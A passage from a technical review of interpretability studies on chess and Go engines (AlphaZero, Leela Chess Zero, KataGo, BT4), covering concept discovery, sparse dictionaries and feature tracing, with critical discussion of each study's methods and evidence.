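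Part of this gain was not specific to the concept. Even when tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been better teaching material in general, perhaps because they came from unusually difficult decisions. A stricter filter would have compared one concept's prototypes with another's, which would be equally difficult but require a different idea.

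Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Almost any chosen line will produce a vector, but the high removal rate suggests that most of these vectors don't capture anything useful in other positions.

### The novelty filter

The second filter asks whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find perpendicular directions that span a set of vectors. Call the directions for the human games h₁, h₂, … and those for AlphaZero's games a₁, a₂, …. The novelty score of a concept vector v is

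min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + β_k h_k)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γ_k a_k)‖²,

where each minimum is over the coefficients β or γ. The first term is the error left after rebuilding v as well as possible from k human directions, and the second is the error with k of AlphaZero's. If v has length 1, the human directions account for 50% of its squared length and AlphaZero's account for 60%, the errors are 0.5 and 0.4 and the score is 0.1.

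The researchers used the same k on both sides because AlphaZero's games have more directions and would otherwise have an advantage. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the test compares the positions that arise in the two sets of games, not AlphaZero's knowledge with a grandmaster's. A human player could understand an idea well but rarely use it, because opponents avoid the positions where it applies. The test may also favour AlphaZero's directions, because the researchers fitted the concept vectors to positions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passes if the difference is always positive,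 however small.

Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty is partly subjective. Almost any complex idea in chess resembles a familiar one, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, and describing it in words makes it sound even more familiar. They argue that an idea can be new because of the positions where it applies, even if its elements are old. This is plausible, but it means that the novelty score alone can't show whether an idea is new to people. The grandmasters' reactions are more direct evidence.

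### Moving the queen away from the attack

The main example in Schut and colleagues' paper is a position where White seems to have a strong attack. Black's king is on f8 with weakened defences, and White's queen and rooks are well placed against it. Most strong players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and try to break through.

AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 (Qc1) to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it relieves the pressure on Black's king and the slow regrouping gives Black time to prepare. They describe the concept, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

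The position counts as a prototype because the concept vector scores the chosen line higher than the rejected one at every step. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose v·z is 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 at the first three steps after Qc1, and 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8 at the same steps of a rejected line that begins with Rxh5. The chosen line scores higher each time, so these steps meet the condition. If the rejected line had scored 1.6 at the second step, the position would not qualify. The test shows only that one direction separates the two lines, and people have to study the positions to work out what that direction means in chess.

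Another concept shows how hard this can be. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster chose a natural developing move for White's ninth move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour matters four moves later, when White can give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at six together. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better after the exchange, but White would be losing if the pawn had not moved there.

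In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn on b4, right in front of its king. The grandmaster missed this idea too. Afterwards, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan to advance the b-pawn "not natural".

Both solutions begin with a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, but Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the solutions have in common. They fitted a graph relating this concept vector to vectors for known concepts. The graph linked the new concept to gaining space and recapturing material. These links are consistent with the puzzles, but they are too general to help a player recognize when to look for such a plan.

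### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, could learn the concepts. In the first phase, each player tried to solve a set of puzzles made from concept prototypes. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

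Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in the first phase and, with one exception, four more in the third. The paper gives a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, apparently counting the first-phase puzzles twice because players saw them again in the second phase. Three players saw 24 different positions, and the fourth saw 31. The researchers chose at random which puzzles to use before the lesson and which to use after it. They did not tell the players which puzzles shared a concept, and they gave no explanations beyond AlphaZero's moves.

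| Player | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which is correct only if the missing puzzle counts as a failure. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

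The players' comments were generally positive. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a move as "something new". They also found the positions very complicated, and one said that an idea was hard to spot even after seeing AlphaZero's solution. Schut and colleagues think that people learn to associate certain types of position with certain plans, while AlphaZero has formed its own associations. They think AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

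### How strong the result is

All four players improved, and the overall rise from 25% to 47% is large for players at this level. But the sample is very small, and the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero.

A standard error that small is inconsistent with the published counts. The net gain was 11 puzzles, and two concepts lost at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 in total. Even if these gains were spread as evenly as possible, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be about 0.32. The average gain would then be 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still significant if the concepts are independent, but they aren't fully independent because four players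 shared them. A simpler test that counts only the direction of each change, eight up and two down, gives a probability of 0.11 that an imbalance at least this large in either direction would arise by chance.

Randomly assigning the puzzles prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but a difference can still arise by chance. If a concept has four easy puzzles and four hard ones, a random split will put at least three of the easy ones in the final test 24% of the time. Each player also had different concepts, so only one person took the test for each concept. Schut and colleagues chose this design because they couldn't tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn and preferred to try many. As a result, nobody can distinguish a concept that is easy to learn from a player who learns quickly.

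The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Before the final test, every player practised on at least a dozen difficult puzzles and saw AlphaZero's solutions. A control group could have spent the same time studying AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles for other concepts. If those players had improved just as much, the gain would have come from practice or from general familiarity with AlphaZero's play. The researchers used random positions as a comparison for the student network, but they had no similar comparison for the human players.

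Familiarity with AlphaZero's solutions could raise players' scores a good deal, because the study in effect scored them on guessing its move. Someone who has studied a dozen solutions may notice that the answer is often a quiet regrouping move or an unexpected sacrifice. If they then start rejecting the first natural move, they will score better without having learned any particular concept. This general lesson would also be easier to learn from a mixed set of unlabelled examples than three or four separate concepts.

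Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, and that they don't know how much this affected the scores. They argue that priming should affect elite players less than weaker ones, because elite players routinely look for such moves anyway. This is a fair point about how hard the players look, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a world-class player who already looks for surprising moves may still have something to learn about which ones AlphaZero prefers.

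Learning to choose the moves AlphaZero chooses could itself be valuable, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any human. But the study measured agreement with AlphaZero's move, not whether the players got better results from their positions. In the bishop puzzle, for example, the published line shows why provoking the pawn move allows the queen sacrifice, but not how much worse White's position is after the grandmaster's simpler move, which earned no points.

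The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them. The fixed time limit, the varying difficulty of the puzzles and overthinking may all have affected the scores. Other researchers can repeat the human part of the study, since the paper includes all the puzzles, but they can't repeat the search for concepts on the same network because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The players' individual answers are also private.

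The method selected positions whose solutions surprised some of the world's best players, and these players predicted AlphaZero's choices better after studying examples. The study does not establish that they improved because they learned the 13 concepts, or that each vector corresponds to a single idea.

### Human concepts in a later chess network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar human concepts, such as control of the centre, rather than new ones, in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Their methods detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

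The decline resembles the pattern in AlphaZero, where probes for many human concepts stopped improving or got worse halfway through the network. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the decline as a drift towards "alien" representations. If they are right, the later layers are a sensible place to search for new concepts, as Schut and colleagues did. But both networks also have to turn information about the position into a choice of move by the last layer. Human concepts could become harder to detect in the later layers simply because the network has finished using them, even if no concepts new to chess players have replaced them.

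## Autoencoders and other sparse decompositions on convolutional chess and Go engines

Schut and colleagues solved for one concept vector at a time. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) trained a whole dictionary on similar data, pairs of good and rejected continuations. AlphaZero's network is private, so Poupart studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same basic design.

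### Where the continuations come from

Poupart used a convolutional version of Leela. The network takes 112 grids of 8×8 numbers as input, which encode the current board, the seven boards before it and facts such as castling rights. It outputs move probabilities, the chances of a win, draw or loss, and an estimate of how many moves remain.

Poupart worked with four training checkpoints of a ten-layer network and named each after its Elo rating. The released weights, in lczero-planning's *saes*, are named after the strongest checkpoint, 4238. Poupart doesn't state in the paper which layer the main dictionary describes.

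The starting positions came from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a computer chess competition. Poupart sampled 200,000 positions for training and 20,000 for testing, then extended each one with a good line and rejected lines. Leela normally chooses moves with a tree search, but these lines came from a simpler score for each move,

U = αV + βM + γP.

V is the network's value for the resulting position, M is a bonus based on the expected length of the game, and P is the move's probability. The score leaves out how often a search visited the move, so it needs only the network's raw output.

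Poupart played matches to choose the weights α, β and γ. On the strongest checkpoint, following the move probabilities alone beat every reported combination. The label on the released weights ends in "policy", which suggests that the good lines also follow only these probabilities. For the rejected lines, Poupart removed the best move and sampled from the others. A "good" line is therefore one that the network's move probabilities favor without search, whereas Schut and colleagues used lines that AlphaZero's search had chosen.

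### Splitting the dictionary in two

Each training example describes one square. It joins the activations at that square in the starting position, h(s₀), to those at a later position on the good line or on a rejected one:

h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁺)] and h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁻)].

These vectors have 256 numbers. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists 128 channels for ten-block networks, so half of each vector probably comes from the starting position and half from the later one.

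The dictionary has 2,048 features in two groups. The shared features, c, should describe what the two lines have in common, and the differentiating features, d, should describe what separates them. To enforce this, Poupart added a contrastive term to the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁.

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm. If a shared feature has strength 2 on the good line and 1.5 on the rejected one, it adds 0.5 to the loss. A differentiating feature with strengths 1.2 and 0.5 adds 0.6, but it adds nothing if either strength is zero.

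Two more terms reinforce the split. One requires the shared features to reconstruct h(s₀) by themselves, and the other requires a linear classifier to predict from the differentiating features whether an example came from a good line.

### Scores and checks

The dictionary explains 81% of the variance with about 73 of its 2,048 features active per example. This is less sparse when compared with the 256 numbers that the features replace. Covering all 64 squares takes about 4,700 active features.

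To check the split, Poupart trained a classifier to recognise good lines in unseen examples. Its precision and recall were 0.575 and 0.557 with the differentiating features, and 0.541 and 0.534 with the shared ones. (The paper's text says the shared features did better, but its table shows the opposite.) If half of the examples came from good lines, the classifier was right about 57% of the time with the differentiating features and 54% with the shared ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the differentiating features were directly optimised for this distinction, 57% is a weak result. One reason may be that the classifier's input covers only one square, and many squares look much the same on both lines.

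Other checks found undesirable features. 153 of the shared features were active less than 0.1% of the time, and 119 of the differentiating features were active more than 10% of the time. Some features had apparently memorised a particular line. One was active on almost every square of a position from that line but inactive on an arbitrarily chosen position. Another feature fired mainly on the corner square a1. It sometimes fired on a8 because Leela's input flips the board when Black is to move.

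Poupart interpreted two features in detail, using the examples that activated them most. The first seems to concern protection. In one position it is active on the king, on a traditionally safe square for the king, and on the path between them. The second seems to concern rook threats by either colour. In one position it is active on a square from which a rook can give check, and in another it responds to a rook that can take a knight.

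Poupart acknowledges picking both features by hand. Poupart didn't measure the second feature's precision and recall, which would be possible with a program that lists every square where a rook can capture something or give check. According to Poupart's web page for the paper, reviewers at a 2024 workshop criticised the hand-picked examples, the unclear choice of layer and the lack of comparison with ordinary autoencoders.

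In a poster, Poupart answers part of this criticism with an ablation experiment on chess puzzles. Poupart replaced the activations with their reconstructions and removed one feature at a time. Removing contrastive features affected the network's predictions more, while removing an ordinary autoencoder's features damaged the reconstruction more. Poupart describes the analysis of the features' relevance as shallow.

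### How much of this is planning

The experiment shows that some contrastive features affect the network's choice of move, but a feature can do that without representing a plan. After a few different moves, two boards differ in where the pieces stand, so a feature for "a rook stands here" would separate them as well as a feature for the plan behind the moves.

The contrastive term also makes it hard to find one important kind of planning, where the network, given the starting position, already represents moves it has yet to play. Because h(s₀) is identical in both halves of a pair, a feature that depends only on h(s₀) has the same strength on both lines. If that strength is 2, the feature adds 4 to the loss as a differentiating feature and nothing as a shared one. Training therefore pushes any such sign of planning into the shared group, while the differentiating group describes later positions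 that the network has already received as input.

More direct evidence would come from predicting future moves from the starting position alone and then intervening on the activations involved. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this for one of Leela's later transformer networks in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

### KataGo's value estimate as a sum over groups of stones

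In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections, or points, of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by occupying its last liberty. KataGo, the open-source engine introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), combines tree search with a convolutional residual network, much as AlphaZero does.

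Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for the combinations of stones behind KataGo's estimate of who is winning. They removed stones from a board and recorded how the estimate changed. This method decomposes the network's output without using its activations, so two networks with the same outputs would get the same decomposition even if their internal computations differed.

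If p is White's estimated chance of winning, the quantity to explain is v = log(p/(1 − p)). The researchers chose five white and five black stones on each board, left all the others in place, and ran the network on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards that result from keeping or removing each of the ten. The AND interaction of a set of stones S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| is the number of stones in S, and v(T) is the score when only the stones in T remain out of the ten. It measures the effect that appears only when every stone in S is present.

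Suppose a black stone on the edge of the board has three liberties, and White fills two of them with stones A and B. Together they threaten to capture the black stone, but neither does so alone. With invented scores of 0.2 for neither stone, 0.5 for only A, 0.4 for only B and 1.5 for both, A adds 0.3 by itself, B adds 0.2 by itself, and their interaction adds 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8.

An OR interaction takes effect when at least one stone in the set is present. If either of two stones is enough to save a white group, the score might be 0 with neither stone and 1 with one or both. Describing this takes three AND interactions (1 for each stone and −1 for the pair) but only one OR interaction.

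Zhou and colleagues divide the score between AND and OR interactions to minimize the sum of their absolute values. Sparse autoencoders use the same L1 idea, but here the AND and OR patterns are defined in advance and the fitting sets only their strengths. They also let each score shift by up to 0.38 to account for noise.

In the first tests, 80 to 85% of the interactions were negligible, but some of this sparsity could come from the method itself. Ten stones have 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions to fit only 1,023 changes in score, so a solution could set half of the interactions to zero even if the network's outputs were random numbers. The full set of interactions also reproduces any function exactly, so a close match with KataGo's scores isn't evidence by itself that the network works this way.

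### Interactions with too many stones

Most of the strong interactions involved many stones, which made them hard to learn from. In one example, three interactions of three stones each also appeared on a second board, but an interaction of eight stones did not. Zhou and colleagues think the network has memorised each such large pattern for one position.

They trace much of the problem to the altered boards. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, so KataGo was trained on few boards where one side has far more, and its score levels off there. Suppose each white stone adds 1 to the score, but the score can't exceed 3. The separate effects of five white stones then total 5, and interactions within groups of four and five stones have to cancel the extra 2, even if those stones form no meaningful shape.

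To reduce this effect, the researchers subtracted a fitted correction for each difference between the numbers of white and black stones. They could also add a heavier penalty on interactions of six or more stones. The large interactions became weaker, and more than 90% of all interactions had only small effects. But the corrected score is no longer exactly KataGo's estimate, and penalising large patterns means the method will find fewer of them whether or not the network relies on them.

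A typical board still had 100 to 250 notable interactions, too many to teach. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for "coalitions", smaller sets of stones that recur in many interactions. A coalition T receives a share of every interaction that contains it:

φ(T) = Σ (|T|/|S|) × [I_and(S) + I_or(S)], summed over all S containing T.

For example, stones 1, 3 and 8 might have an interaction of 0.5 by themselves, 0.4 with stone 9, and −0.5 with stones 4 and 5. Their coalition would then score 0.5 + (3/4 × 0.4) − (3/5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Positive scores favour White.

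The researchers marked 50 coalitions with guidance from professional players. Some scores made sense to the players. In one game, stones 3 and 8 scored better with either white stone 1 or white stone 2 than with both, and the players agreed that stone 2 was a wasted move once the others were there. The players couldn't explain why, in the same game, stones 6, 7 and 8 scored 1.00 for White while stones 3, 6 and 7 scored 1.15 for Black.

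Zhou and colleagues present such conflicts as possible new insights into Go, but they could equally come from the unnatural boards or from the way the method divides credit. The players were also co-authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The study's stated aim is to teach people, but it includes no test like the one Schut and colleagues gave to grandmasters.

### Inside Go engines

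As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on a Go engine's activations. The newest work on explaining Go positions, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), uses short programs instead of activations. Language models wrote the programs, each of which tests a position for some property, and Press and Golubev kept those that were true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. One program compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties.

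Press and Golubev scored the programs by how well they separated good continuations from bad ones in unseen positions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best set averaged 0.314, compared with 0.159 when the same model proposed explanations directly. Press and Golubev don't claim that these properties match KataGo's reasoning, but the programs could supply the list of facts needed to score a Go dictionary.

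Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) is the closest study of activations. It examines Leela Zero, a Go engine with 40 residual blocks and 256 channels, without using a dictionary, and mentions matrix factorisation only as future work. It mainly studies the ladder, a sequence in which the attacker chases a group diagonally across the board and captures it at the edge, unless a defending stone (a "breaker") is in the way.

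Haoxing Du ran the network on a board without a ladder breaker, but replaced one channel's values in the first five layers with those from a run with a breaker. This produced 79.9% of the change in the ladder move's log probability that a real breaker causes. Doing the same with the next most important channel produced 15.7%.

### A dictionary for single squares or for the whole board

Training a dictionary on a convolutional network such as Leela Zero requires choosing what counts as one example. One option is to treat each square's channel values as a separate example and use the same dictionary for all of them, as Poupart did and as *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) did for an image network. The other is to join all the squares into one long vector. This choice doesn't arise for transcript models, because their residual stream already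 describes the whole board in a single vector.

A per-square dictionary needs far fewer weights than a whole-board one. With 256 channels and eight features per input value, its decoder has about 524,000 weights. At the same ratio, a whole-board dictionary needs 2.1 billion for chess and 68 billion for 19×19 Go. Each Go position also supplies 361 examples instead of one. A single per-square feature can represent "a rook attacks this square" anywhere on the board, while a whole-board dictionary may need 64 separate features. Similarly, the 768 combinations of piece and square in chess reduce to 12 kinds of piece for a per-square dictionary. Coverage scores from the two kinds of dictionary are therefore not directly comparable.

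A per-square feature can reflect distant pieces if the network has already moved that information there. In Leela Zero, information travels at most two points per block in each direction, so it needs at least nine blocks to cross the board. Haoxing Du found that information about a point mostly stays at that point, which is a reason to use per-square dictionaries.

Some information has no natural location on the board. Leela Zero stores its evaluation of the pass move along the top edge of the board and shifts some channels down by a row to make room. The same channel value can therefore have a different meaning in the top row than elsewhere, and a per-square dictionary isn't given the row as input. The network also spreads its estimate of who is winning over two interlocking checkerboard patterns. A per-square dictionary could find the local contributions, but only a whole-board dictionary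 could represent the total as a single feature.

Neither option guarantees one feature per idea. Go positions keep their meaning when rotated, but Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for ladders in each of the four directions, so a faithful dictionary would probably need at least four ladder features. The network's own channels, such as the one for ladder breakers, are also a strong baseline. Poupart compared contrastive features with those of an ordinary autoencoder, but not with Leela's channels.

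## Tracing moves through a grandmaster-level chess transformer

Leela's transformer networks keep a separate vector for each square, so a dictionary trained on them works square by square. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on every layer of one of these networks, BT4, and used them to trace how it chooses a move without tree search.

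### One vector for each square

BT4 receives a position as 64 tokens, one for each square. Each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers that passes through 15 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP. The policy head scores each move from the final vectors of only two squares, the move's source and target.

BT4 plays at grandmaster level while running the network only once per move. It solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles from the chess site Lichess. It also won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

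### Replacing both halves of a layer

Lin and colleagues trained a TopK transcoder for each MLP. With x as the MLP's input on one square and ŷ as the prediction of its output,

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E) and ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

Each transcoder has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on each square.

A transcoder can't show how a bishop on one square affects another square, because that information travels through attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a sparse replacement for attention layers and tested it on language models. The paper argues that attention heads, like polysemantic neurons, can each do several unrelated jobs, and that several heads can share one job. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over more than one of the original heads.

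Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of simpler ones. An ordinary head copies many numbers from one token to another. Each of the new heads reads a single number from every token and writes along a single direction. For one head and a target token i,

v_j = w_V · x_j,

z_i = A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + …, and

output_i = z_i w_O.

Each head computes A_ij, the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, in the usual way. At each token, only the heads with the largest z contribute to the output. In BT4, that is 30 of 16,384 heads per square. Lin and colleagues treat each head as a dictionary feature because it has one strength and one output direction.

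The separate terms A_ij v_j show how much each square contributes to a feature's strength. Suppose a feature on h7 gives 60% of its attention to d3, where v is 5, and the other 40% to squares where v is 0.1. Its strength is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 3.04, and d3 contributes 3 of that. He et al. call this breakdown the z pattern.

The new heads are not fully independent, because groups of them use the same weights to determine attention shares. He and colleagues shared these weights and kept them at full size because simplifying them reduced accuracy. Most of their heads were also inactive. Lin and colleagues added a training term to reduce the number of dead features and started training from BT4's attention weights.

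Both kinds of replacement were trained on 800 million tokens, or 12.5 million positions. Each explains more than 60% of the variance in its layer's output. Attention in the middle layers is the hardest to reproduce. Features are tested by editing the original network rather than running the replacements in its place. This prevents reconstruction errors from building up across layers, but the explanation of a move still omits anything the dictionaries miss, which may be up to 40% of the variance in some layers.

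### Checking features against the rules

The dictionaries contain 491,520 features in total. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for 21 of them and measured how well each rule predicted the squares where its feature was active. They counted a feature as active when its strength exceeded 10% of its maximum. The table gives nine of the results, with F1 calculated from the published precision and recall.

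| Proposed meaning | Kind and layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Square an own bishop can reach | Attention, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% | 0.92 |
| Enemy piece that an own pawn can capture | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| Target square of the network's top move | Transcoder, 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% | 0.88 |
| Square where an own queen or rook can give mate | Transcoder, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% | 0.69 |
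| Square an enemy rook defends along its rank | Attention, 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% | 0.38 |
| Check that costs the player a queen or rook | Transcoder, 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% | 0.20 |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| Pawn capture that gives check or attacks the queen | Transcoder, 13 | 74.0% | 7.7% | 0.14 |

The perfect scores are the least informative because they are for piece locations, which are already in the input. Features for captures and bishop moves are better evidence that the dictionaries find information that has to be derived from the input.

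Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of many tactical features to rules that are broader than the features, as with the pin detector in Karvonen and colleagues' study. This explanation is plausible when precision is close to 100%, but it leaves the feature's exact meaning unknown. For example, one attention feature fires only on squares of the same colour as the player's king, so its precision is 100%. But it fires on only 8.6% of those squares, which make up half the board, and the rule doesn't explain what distinguishes the squares where it fires from the rest.

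This explanation works less well for precision of 65 to 75%, because a narrower version of the rule would not account for activity outside the original rule. The mate feature's rule is looser than its label, since it accepts any square where a queen or rook can give check, yet more than a third of the feature's activity falls outside it.

The researchers selected the 21 features as examples, so the scores don't show how many of the other features have a clear meaning. Three players, with chess ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, evaluated the feature types more generally. They scored features and ordinary MLP neurons, without knowing which were which, from 1 to 5 on how consistent the activity was and how complex the pattern seemed.

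| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Sparse attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

Poupart's study of Leela's channels lacked this comparison with a network's own units, and the dictionary features clearly scored higher. To keep the comparison blind, Lin and colleagues showed the players the attention features without their z patterns, which may have lowered those features' scores. They don't report how many features the players rated or how closely the players agreed.

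### Building a pathway for one move

Lin and colleagues call the set of features behind a move, with the connections between them, a reasoning pathway. They edit a feature by changing the residual stream from h to

h + αaw,

where a is the feature's strength, w is its output direction and α determines the size of the edit. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. For a chosen move, they proceed as follows.

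1. Remove each active feature in turn, run the rest of the network, and record the change in the move's probability.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects, which was 200 features in the main example.
3. For each pair of these features in different layers, remove the earlier one and record the percentage change in the later one. If the later feature falls from 4 to 3, the effect is −25%.
4. Draw a connection between the two wherever the effect is large enough, with a cut-off of 10% of the later feature's strength.

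They then group features with similar meanings to make the diagram readable. They mostly apply the method to moves with a probability above 25%, because results for less likely moves are noisier.

The Othello circuit tracing described earlier split up the activations from one unaltered run. This method needs a separate run for every feature it removes, and a position can have as many as 57,600 active features (30 on each of 64 squares, in 30 half-layers). But it captures how removing a feature changes attention and everything else downstream. It shows that two features are connected but not the route between them, which may pass through features outside the pathway.

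### A checkmate with a probability of 28.8%

In the paper's main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7). The white bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from capturing it. BT4 gives Qxh7 a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn (fxg7) and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7 (Qxd7).

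BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so it very rarely ranks another move above an immediate mate, as it does here. Although Lin and colleagues call the case representative, it may be more useful for explaining a rare error than for showing how the network normally finds a mate.

The researchers first examined how information about the bishop reaches h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and take information from d3. Blocking this attention sharply reduced the features' activity on h7 but lowered the probability of Qxh7 only from 28.8% to 23.4%.

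One reason may be that other features carry the same information. The three features write in nearly parallel directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network spreads one function over several layers. To suppress the whole function, they subtracted twice each feature's contribution (α = −2), which reduced the probability to 0.7%.

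The larger effect is harder to interpret because subtracting a feature twice replaces its contribution with an equal and opposite one, which may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. Lin and colleagues show that a move's probability usually changes in proportion to α between −2 and 2, with an average correlation of 0.96, but they edited random features one at a time, not three similar ones together. Changing three unrelated features on h7 by the same amount would show how much of the collapse is specific to the bishop.

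The second experiment changed a layer-0 attention feature that marks squares an enemy rook defends along its rank. In this position, the feature is active on the knight's square, g7, but not on h7. The researchers copied its activity from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn on h7 and Black could answer Qxh7 by taking the queen. The probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

This is the most convincing of the three experiments, because the edit uses a strength that the feature already has elsewhere on the same board and the probability moves in the direction expected from chess logic. The edit also changed several later features on h7. Two of them, one for a knight blocking a rook's protection and one for queen checks near the king, dropped to zero. These drops may overstate the effect, because a feature also goes to zero if it slips from 30th place to 31st.

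The feature labelled as a mate target fell by only 31.5%, although Qxh7 would no longer be mate if the rook defended h7. The move would still be check, so the small decline makes sense if the feature detects checks in general, as its rule suggests. Lin and colleagues didn't copy an unrelated feature to h7 for comparison, so some of the fall in probability could come from disturbing that square at all.

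### The pawn on g2

The third experiment had the largest effect, but its explanation was the least satisfactory. Taking White's g2 pawn off the board raised the probability of Qxh7 to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects an own pawn on g2 had nearly the same effect.

| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7 | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
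| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The close match shows that BT4 relies on this feature to represent the pawn, but it does not explain why a pawn that plays no part in the mate makes the mate so much less likely.

Lin and colleagues propose that the network gives too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3. When they removed the pawn feature, the strength of a later feature associated with queen exchanges fell by 37%. That strength correlates with whether the player's own queen is protected (0.52), so they infer that without the pawn feature the network treats the queen as unprotected, which favours moving it.

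This can account for only a small part of the change. Directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature, at double strength, raised the probability of Qxh7 by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 61.8 for removing the pawn feature. The suppression also raised the probability of Qxd7, another queen move, by 2.0 points, as expected if the network favours moving the queen. But removing the pawn feature nearly eliminated Qxd7.

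A feature for rook and queen threats also disappeared from g2 and appeared on g7. Copying its original activity to g7 on the normal board reduced the probability of fxg7 from 35.8% to 32.6%, again a much smaller drop than the fall to 1.2%. Most of the g2 pawn's effect therefore remains unexplained.

Lin and colleagues say they checked all the features in this example against rules, but the published list of 21 lacks at least five of those features, including the queen-exchange feature, whose meaning is central to the explanation.

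A separate study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), supports the general idea that caution can override a winning move. It examined a smaller Leela transformer by working out which move the network would choose if it skipped all the layers after a given point. The study collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer preferred the right move but the final output did not, and almost half of these led to checkmate. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. When the activations were pushed away from concern with the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

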